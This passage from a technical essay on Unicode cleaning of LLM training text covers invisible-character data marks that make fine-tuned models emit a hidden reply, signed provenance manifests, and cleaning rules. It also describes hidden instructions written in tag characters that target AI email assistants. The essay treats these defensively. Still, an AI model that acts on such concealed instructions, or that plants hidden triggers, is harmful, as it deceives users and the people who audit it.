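4. The owner checks whether the model's continuation contains the reply, then repeats the test with the unused marks and ranks them all.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on collections of blog posts, poems or news articles, usually with 1,000 texts each, 40 or 60 of them marked. They tested five marks for each model and collection, along with 99 unused marks. In more than 100,000 prompts, no model wrote the reply paired with an unused mark. They report that the test detected 96.7% of the real marks with no false positives.

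That percentage corresponds to 29 of 30 combinations of mark, model and collection, so the true detection rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The single failure also casts doubt on another calculation. If each prompt has a probability p of producing the reply and the prompts are independent, the chance of missing a mark in X prompts is

(1 − p)^X

For Mistral and the news articles, the formula put the chance of a mark failing completely at about 10⁻²⁵, yet one of the five marks did. Results from different prompts evidently aren't independent, since a model that hasn't learned a mark will fail on all of them. An owner may therefore do better to use several marks than to repeat the same test.

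The method needs a minimum number of marked documents. Llama wrote the reply in 16% of tests after training on 30 marked blog posts, 69% after 40 and 73% after 50. The rates rose when the training set also contained marks from other owners, with up to 50 different marks in all.

These results apply only to fine-tuning. Each model was trained on the marked documents three times in a small collection, whereas pretraining may include each document only once among billions. The researchers don't claim that their marks would work in pretraining. Detection also requires the model's output to arrive unchanged. ChatGPT's web version drops most of the researchers' 130 characters, so an owner would have to build marks for that service from a smaller set.

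Someone who wants to remove the marks can do so easily. The researchers acknowledge that stripping zero-width characters or filtering suspicious ones is enough. They also changed 2,000 documents in ways that didn't target invisible characters and counted how many marks stayed intact:

| Change to the text | Invisible marks intact | Homoglyph marks intact |
|---|---|---|
| All letters in lower case | 100% | 0% |
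| Random spelling errors | 100% | 0% |
| Half the words replaced with synonyms | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Some tokens repeated or deleted | 58.4% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 0% | 0% |

The table shows which marks survive in the text, not whether a model trained on that text would still reveal them. The researchers consider paraphrasing too expensive for an entire training set. But fine-tuning sets, where the method works best, are often small, so cost may not deter a developer from paraphrasing them.

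Losing a mark can make the test miss a model that used the text, but it can't falsely implicate a developer who didn't use it. Someone who knows a published mark could falsely implicate a developer by copying the mark into unrelated documents, because a model trained on those may then write the reply. The researchers leave this problem to future work.

### Signed records in variation selectors

Invisible characters can also carry an open statement about where a text came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records, called *manifests*, of who made a file and how. Its method for plain text starts with U+FEFF and then writes each byte of the manifest as one variation selector.

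A 2,000-byte manifest becomes 2,000 variation selectors, which take up nearly 8,000 bytes in UTF-8 but are invisible on screen. If text programs followed Freytag and colleagues' criteria, a reader would see a long row of boxes after a signed article.

A manifest and a secret data mark have different uses. The manifest includes a hash of the visible text, so the check fails if someone moves the manifest to another article or changes a word. This protects it against the copying attack that could defeat Li and colleagues' marks. But a manifest can't show whether a model trained on the article, and anyone can delete it, leaving an article that looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

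### When cleaning removes evidence

Stripping and folding help an auditor who searches the corpus, but if a developer applies them to the training text, they also remove the marks that an owner could have tested for:

| Cleaning | Disguised duplicates it can reveal | Homoglyph marks | Invisible marks | C2PA manifests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | none of these disguises | stay | stay | stay |
| NFKC | styled letters, unusual spaces | mostly stay | stay | stay |
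| Stripping | words split by invisible characters | stay | removed | removed if it covers variation selectors |
| Folding | words with look-alikes | removed | stay | stay |

NFKC can make a few homoglyph marks visible. Wei and colleagues replace the letter c with ϲ, a Greek letter that looks the same. NFKC converts this to the ordinary Greek ς, so "case" would appear as "ςase".

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* measured how much of such marks remains after text in 40 languages is normalized, copied or cleaned, using a detector that has the secret key and the original text. On average, NFC left 99% of the marks' capacity and NFKC left 83%. Copying that drops zero-width characters left 51%. Full cleaning, which combines stripping, folding and compatibility mappings, made the marks undetectable in every language.

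Partial cleaning makes marks harder to detect in some languages than in others. When copying removed zero-width characters, the detector needed about two characters of English or Persian text to find a mark but 93 of Lao, because Unicode has few look-alikes for Lao letters. Marks in Lao text therefore depend more on invisible characters, which are the easiest marks to strip.

The owners' marks can also interfere with deduplication. Li and colleagues' method alters about every eighth word, which leaves only about three-eighths of five-word sequences unchanged. The similarity between a marked article and an unmarked copy is then about 0.23, so deduplication with FineWeb's settings would almost certainly miss the match unless the comparison step removes the invisible characters.

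Data owners argue that they need marks because they have few other ways to check what developers do. Wei and colleagues point out that EU law lets copyright holders opt out of most text and data mining, but an owner can't enforce the opt-out without knowing who used the text. Li and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish only a summary of their training content, which may be too general to identify a particular work. A developer who strips every invisible character may therefore destroy the only evidence these owners could obtain.

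Pipeline developers have good reasons to strip the characters anyway. A secret mark has no readable meaning, so a program can't easily tell it from other hidden data, such as an instruction to an AI agent. The marks also work by making a model write invisible junk, which a developer would reasonably regard as a defect. A manifest of 2,000 selectors could also add thousands of useless tokens to a short article.

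The two sides' interests sometimes coincide. Li and colleagues argue that a quality filter that rejects a marked document suits an owner who doesn't want the work used. But a pipeline that deletes the mark and keeps the article harms the owner.

A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping the original text. *Data interference* recommends storing each original spelling in markup beside its normalized form, so that searches find the plain word and the evidence is preserved. If a court or regulator later gained access to the original files, an owner could search them for the exact mark, and finding it would be more direct proof than any statistical test of the model. But an owner who can access only the model gains nothing from these files and has to trust the developer to keep them.

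Owners can also choose marks that character stripping and folding don't affect. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms, such as "quick" with "speedy". The paper reports that six marked records are enough for a statistically significant result, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. However, the method changes the author's wording, which a poet or lawyer may not accept. It also relies on membership inference, so Zhang and colleagues' objection about unknown false-positive rates still applies.

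## Which cleaning rules to use, and where

Stripping every invisible character from a corpus removes data marks, but it also removes characters that correct spelling requires. Some visible characters that look decorative also carry meaning. The right rules depend on what the text is for, because a search index can tolerate damage that training data can't.

### What careless cleaning breaks

In Persian, the words for "names" and "a letter" differ only by a non-joiner. Deleting it leaves a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning, so a spell checker wouldn't flag the error. Davis and Suignard also cite the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which needs a non-joiner to keep two consonants apart, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka, which contains a joiner and a space. The name is still legible without the space but looks unacceptable without the joiner. A language model doesn't process the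 shapes of letters, but it can't learn to write joiners from training text that lacks them.

Many emoji depend on joiners too. In the Unicode Consortium's 2026 draft of its emoji standard, a woman astronaut consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a rocket. If a pipeline strips the joiner, every device shows a woman next to a rocket. Software that lacks the combined picture also shows two separate emoji, but it leaves the joiner in the text, so other devices can still draw the astronaut. Deleting tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into identical black flags.

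NFKC damages fractions as well as exponents. It turns 5¼% into 51/4%, which is 12.75%. Whistler warns that mathematical notation uses some styled letters to distinguish meanings. For example, an author may write a vector as a bold 𝐱 and an ordinary number as x, and NFKC makes the two identical.

Deleting accents is hard to reverse. According to Gorman and Pinter, programs that restore missing marks get just over 10% of words wrong in Hebrew and more than 40% in Vietnamese. The usual method is also inconsistent, turning é into e but leaving the Polish ł and the Danish ø unchanged because Unicode doesn't treat their strokes as separate marks.

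Applying a folding table to a whole document damages Russian text. The Russian word сор ("litter") turns into the English word "cop", and most longer words end up as a mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters.

Cleaning can also change how source code runs. A rule that collapses repeated spaces can break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, and lines indented by four and by eight spaces would both end up with one space. Normalization leaves plain ASCII unchanged, so it can't affect most code, but NFKC can change what a program does if the code contains other characters. Python applies NFKC to names in the code but not to the text that its `getattr()` function looks up, as paultendo notes. If a program uses `getattr()` to look up an attribute named "file" but spells it with the joined character ﬁ, the lookup fails. After a pipeline converts the code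 to NFKC, the same lookup succeeds.

### One passage, six treatments

The following passage mixes honest text with disguises:

> A café in Wales [Welsh flag] sells 10² cards with the words [Persian for "a letter"] and сор. To order, pay, pay or 𝐩𝐚𝐲 today.

The accent in "café" is a separate code point. The first "pay" contains a zero-width space, the second contains a Cyrillic а, and the third is written in bold mathematical letters. An instruction written in tag characters follows the final full stop.

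The table shows what each treatment does on its own. "Strip all" deletes every default ignorable character, and "fold all" replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes everywhere, using a small lookup table. A dash means no change.

| Item | NFC | NFKC | Strip all | Strip by context | Fold all | Fold mixed words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| café with a separate accent | repairs | repairs | – | – | – | – |
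| 10² | – | damages: 102 | – | – | – | – |
| Persian "a letter" | – | – | damages: "names" | – | – | – |
| Welsh flag | – | – | damages: black flag | – | – | – |
| Russian сор | – | – | – | – | damages: cop | – |
| pay with a zero-width space | – | – | repairs | repairs | – | – |
| pay with a Cyrillic а | – | – | – | – | repairs | repairs |
| 𝐩𝐚𝐲 in bold letters | – | repairs | – | – | – | – |
| Hidden instruction | – | – | removes | removes | – | – |

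Together, NFC, stripping by context and folding mixed-script words handle every disguise except the bold letters, and they damage nothing in this passage. Adding NFKC would repair the bold word but turn the exponent into ordinary text. A pipeline can avoid this choice by applying NFKC only to a separate copy used for matching.

### The procedure

The steps below produce a cautiously cleaned text. The last column gives the basis for each one.

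| Step | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode | Convert the bytes to Unicode and resolve escape codes | reasoning |
| 2. Preserve | Keep the downloaded bytes, with a hash of them | reasoning |
| 3. Log | Count unusual characters and record their positions and neighbours | reasoning, plus one email campaign found this way |
| 4. Normalize | Apply NFC | measurement: small gains in multilingual models |
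| 5. Strip | Delete invisible characters where their context gives them no function | Unicode's rules for each script; no test on training data |
| 6. Normalize again | Repeat NFC | follows from Unicode's definitions |
| 7. Fold | Replace look-alikes, but only in words that mix scripts | measurement for small tables on English text; reasoning for the limit to mixed words |

The hash in step 2 should cover the bytes as downloaded. Öhman and colleagues calculated theirs after normalization, which helps find duplicates but can't be used later to verify what the downloaded file contained. A pipeline can store both hashes.

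The choice of NFC in step 4 is open to question. Gorman and Pinter write that any of the four forms will do if a project uses it consistently. That is true for the accents they studied, but they didn't test formulas or fractions, which NFKC damages. Advice from the W3C, which sets web standards, also seems inconsistent. Whistler cites W3C specifications that recommend NFC for all content, whereas docs.rs' *basic-text 0.19.2* cites W3C guidance against requiring normalization for stored text, because normalization can remove distinctions that users intended.

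NFC does lose a few such distinctions. For example, it replaces some variant Chinese characters used in Japanese names with the standard forms. But it never changes text that uses only the first 256 code points, which cover most Western European writing. Keeping the original alongside an NFC copy satisfies both pieces of advice.

### Which invisible characters to keep

Step 5 needs a rule for each class of character:

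| Character | Keep it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | in a valid flag | delete |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | in scripts that use them; joiners also inside emoji | delete |
| Variation selectors | after a character with which Unicode lists them | delete |
| Zero-width space | in Khmer, Thai and other scripts that don't put spaces between words | delete |
| Soft hyphen | never | delete |
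| No-break space | where typography matters | replace with an ordinary space |
| Bidirectional marks and isolates | in text with right-to-left letters | delete |
| Bidirectional overrides | never without a check | put the text in display order, then delete |

A 2022 proposal from the Unicode Consortium sets out the test for flags. The sequence must begin with a black flag (U+1F3F4), continue with only tag digits and lowercase tag letters, and end with a closing tag (U+E007F). The program subtracts hexadecimal E0000 from the code point of each tag digit or letter and looks up the result in a list of region codes. For the Welsh flag, the result is "gbwls". Without the lookup, an attacker could write a hidden sentence after a black flag.

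A list of only the three British flags would be too short. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, the codes for every country's subdivisions are valid, and WhatsApp already had a Texas flag in 2020.

To decide whether to keep an emoji joiner, a program must check more than the two neighbouring characters. In the Consortium's code for a male detective, a variation selector comes between the detective and the joiner, and in other emoji a skin-tone character does. A rule that required an emoji directly before the joiner would break both. It is safer to keep the joiner whenever an emoji comes after it and an emoji, with or without a selector or skin tone, comes before it than to compare whole sequences with the Consortium's list, because an old list would break new emoji.

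For joiners in words, Davis and Suignard define three permitted contexts:

- A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- A non-joiner may follow a *virama*, the sign that removes a consonant's vowel, if another letter comes next.
- A joiner may follow a virama, unless a vowel sign comes next.

These rules are meant for identifiers, such as user names, and are too strict for ordinary text. They deliberately leave out religious texts and textbooks that show half-forms of letters in isolation. They also don't cover a joiner before a virama, although Davis and Suignard note that it often changes a word's appearance. Bengali uses this sequence in everyday loanwords such as "rally".

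A training pipeline should therefore delete joiners between Latin, Greek, Cyrillic or Chinese characters, where they almost never matter, and keep them in Arabic and Indic scripts. In those scripts, it can use the three contexts to decide which joiners to log. It can still delete a joiner that repeats the one before it, which removes many hidden messages written in binary code. But someone could hide a message in well-placed joiners, so a model that acts on the text needs stricter rules.

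### Folding only in mixed-script words

Unicode's table of confusable characters isn't meant for step 7. Davis and Suignard write that its mappings "should definitely not be used" to normalize identifiers. The tests on AI-text detectors support this warning, because the full table changed far more clean English documents than a small table did.

A safer rule is to change only words that mix Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones. The program uses a small table of close look-alikes to try to convert each of these words into the main script of the surrounding text. It keeps the change only if every letter ends up in that script. Otherwise, it leaves the word unchanged and logs it.

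| Word | Surrounding text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "funding" with a Cyrillic і | English | "funding" in Latin letters |
| "pay" with a Cyrillic а | English | "pay" in Latin letters |
| работа ("work") with a Latin a | Russian | работа in Cyrillic letters |
| работа with a Latin a | English | no change, because б has no Latin twin |
| kΩ (kilohm) | English | no change, because Ω has no Latin twin |
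| сор | English | no change, because the word is all Cyrillic |

The surrounding text matters because every letter in "pay" has a Cyrillic look-alike, so the word alone doesn't show which script its author meant. Even with that context, the rule could turn the k in kΩ into a Greek kappa on a Greek page, so it needs a list of exceptions for units. It also misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters. It is safe to convert such words only in the matching copy.

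The mixed-script test must also allow for languages that combine scripts. Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two scripts of its own, and Davis and Suignard treat that combination as a single writing system. They count bold mathematical letters as common to all scripts, so the test doesn't flag 𝐩𝐚𝐲.

### Why the order matters

A web page can contain a zero-width space as the escape code `&#8203;`, which is all ASCII. A program that removes invisible characters before decoding escape codes will miss it, and the decoder will then put a zero-width space into the cleaned text.

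The same thing happens when a later program decodes the text again. For example, an HTML tutorial has to contain `&amp;#8203;` so that a browser shows the seven ordinary characters `&#8203;`. If another program in the pipeline treats the decoded text as HTML and decodes it again, those characters become a zero-width space. Pipelines should decode text only as often as the file format requires, because decoding everything repeatedly at the start would ruin the tutorial. They should also clean the text again after every later step that decodes or generates text, such as reading a data file, running OCR or asking a model for a translation.

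A pipeline has to log invisible characters before stripping them, because it can't count them afterwards. Keyword filters have to run after stripping. Otherwise they will miss "funding" when an invisible character splits it into "fun" and "ding", and stripping will then restore the word in the filtered text.

A pipeline also has to strip invisible characters before it folds lookalike letters. Suppose a spammer writes *pay* with a Cyrillic р, then a zero-width space, then the Latin letters "ay". A program that treats the zero-width space as a word boundary finds one Cyrillic word and one Latin word, so it has no mixed-script word to repair. If the space is stripped first, the program finds one mixed-script word and can repair it.

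The second round of NFC is necessary because an invisible character may have kept a letter and its accent apart. Pipelines that cut documents into passages should do so after cleaning. Cutting first could separate a flag's tag characters from the black flag that makes them valid, and the cleaning program would then delete the tag characters. Whistler notes that any piece of a normalized text is itself normalized, so the passages will still be in NFC.

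### Separate copies for separate jobs

One cleaned version can't serve every purpose, so a pipeline should make several from the same original:

| Copy | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | audits, disputes, later changes to the rules |
| Matching copy | strip all invisible characters, apply NFKC, fold broadly, ignore case | spam and safety filters, duplicate detection, searches |
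| Training copy | the seven steps above | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Copy for a model that acts | the seven steps, stricter rules for joiners, and a warning | agents and email assistants |

Damage in the matching copy matters little, because nobody reads it and no model is trained on it. If the program treats both sides of a comparison the same way, 10² still matches 10². The main problem is false matches. For example, a Russian page about litter may match the English word "cop", because the Russian word "сор" looks the same. A program can catch these by checking each match against the training copy before it deletes a document. As with a search index, the program must rebuild any stored skeletons when the Unicode data changes.

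The argument for cleaning training data gently is that some losses are permanent. A model can learn from context that a word with a stray zero-width space is the ordinary word, but it can't recover an exponent that NFKC has removed from its training text. Nobody has published a direct test of this argument.

A model that can send emails or make payments needs more protection. Microsoft recommends normalizing messages before an AI assistant reads them, in the same way as for a spam filter. Removing invisible characters is good advice, and in a test on retrieval pipelines it blocked most instructions that relied on zero-width characters. But folding and NFKC carry risks for an assistant that they don't carry for a filter, because an assistant that reads an interest rate of 5¼% as 51/4% could act on the wrong number.

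The rules for joiners can be stricter here than in training text, because the developer usually knows which languages the users write. If users write only English, the assistant can delete every joiner outside emoji.

The application should also decode what it removes. Subtracting E0000 from each tag character's code point can reveal a sentence such as "forward this invoice", and the application can run its usual filters on the decoded text. It should log that text for people to read but keep it out of the model's input, where it could still work as an instruction. The model or the user needs only a short warning that the document contained hidden text.

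None of these copies protects a reader from a misleading font or from white text, which contain only ordinary characters.

### Deleting, marking or rejecting

When a rule finds a misplaced character, the program can delete it, put something visible in its place, or refuse the document.

Deleting invisible characters restores the words they split and suits most training text. However, anyone who sees only the cleaned text can't tell that someone attempted obfuscation, and deletion can join two words if the character stood where a space should be.

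A visible marker, such as "[hidden character]", shows where a hidden character was. Similarly, the draft emoji standard suggests showing a thin visible "glue" sign between the separate pictures when a device can't combine an emoji. Markers work well on a screen where a person reviews a document. They are a poor choice for training text, because they split words and the model may learn to write them. An author can also forge a marker by typing "[hidden character]" as ordinary text, so an application that warns a model should send the warning separately from the document.

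Rejection is the safest choice when one bad document could do serious harm and a person can review the rejected ones. An email that asks an assistant to pay an invoice and contains a sentence in tag characters is a good candidate. For web text, a broad rejection rule does more harm than good. A pipeline that dropped every page with a zero-width character would lose much of the Persian web, along with many pages whose only zero-width characters are in a family emoji. It would also make it easy to get someone else's page excluded by posting a comment with hidden characters on it. Rejecting only pages with long hidden messages avoids most of these losses.

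These recommendations are based on reasoning, because researchers have measured how well deletion restores text but have not compared deletion, markers and rejection in the same pipeline.

### Testing the rules

A developer needs to know how often the rules damage honest text and how often they repair disguised text. The first measure is

false-change rate = clean documents that the rules damage / clean documents tested

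Someone who reads the language has to decide what counts as damage. Deleting a Persian non-joiner counts, but using NFC to combine a letter and its separate accent into one character doesn't. The test also has to report the damage rate for each language separately. If the rules damage all 100 Persian documents in a sample of 10,000 and no others, the overall rate is only 1%.

A cleaning rule can damage text even if a small sample shows no damage. If the rule damages a fraction r of documents, the chance that a sample of n contains no damaged ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so 300 Persian documents without an error rule out a rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 damaged documents in a million.

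To measure repair, a developer can disguise clean documents automatically, clean them, and count how many come back. Shill and Nandi compared each result with the untouched original, so a text counted as a failure if NFKC had changed something else in it. A fairer measure cleans both versions:

recovery = share of documents for which clean(disguised text) = clean(original text)

By this measure, their result of 97% for zero-width characters would be 100%. But a program that deleted every character would also score 100%, so the figure means little without the false-change rate. The test should include disguises the developer didn't have in mind when writing the rules, since a folding table does well on the letters it was built for.

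Another test is to clean every document twice. If the second pass changes anything, the steps are in the wrong order or one of them undoes another.

A short list of difficult cases can catch mistakes whenever someone edits the rules. It could include:

- Persian "a letter", Malayalam "eyewitness", Sinhala "Sri Lanka" and Bengali "rally"
- the flags of Wales and Texas, the woman astronaut and the male detective
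- 10², 5¼, kΩ and a vector in bold type
- сор, and the accented Greek words for "law" and "county"
- a Python function with two levels of indentation

Shill and Nandi tested only English, and no published study reports false-change rates for a complete set of cleaning rules across many languages. A developer who works with other languages has to measure these rates.

### Publishing a record of the changes

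Gorman and Pinter point out that even detailed documentation often doesn't show how developers prepared a model's training text. Outsiders can therefore only guess which step removed the joiners missing from mT5's vocabulary.

Öhman and colleagues come closer to what is needed. They published their code, and for each document that failed a quality filter, they saved the reason in its metadata. But their paper doesn't say how many soft hyphens or no-break spaces they removed, or from which languages. A more useful record would contain:

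- the cleaning program, its settings and the version of Unicode it uses
- the number of documents changed and rejected in each language
- the number of times each code point was deleted or replaced, and in which scripts
- a random sample of changes, with the text before and after
- the results of the tests on clean and disguised text

The Unicode version matters because the rules change between versions. Davis and Suignard's 2025 edition of the Unicode security standard allowed a vowel mark between a non-joiner and the next letter. The 2026 edition, by Josh Hadley and Roozbeh Pournader, no longer does, so the same program could delete different characters after an update.

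Counts by script would let speakers of a language notice a mistake that the developers missed. If the record showed that a pipeline had deleted two million non-joiners between Persian letters, a Persian reader would know that something was wrong. Authors could also learn from the counts whether the pipeline erases invisible data marks, although not whether it erased theirs.
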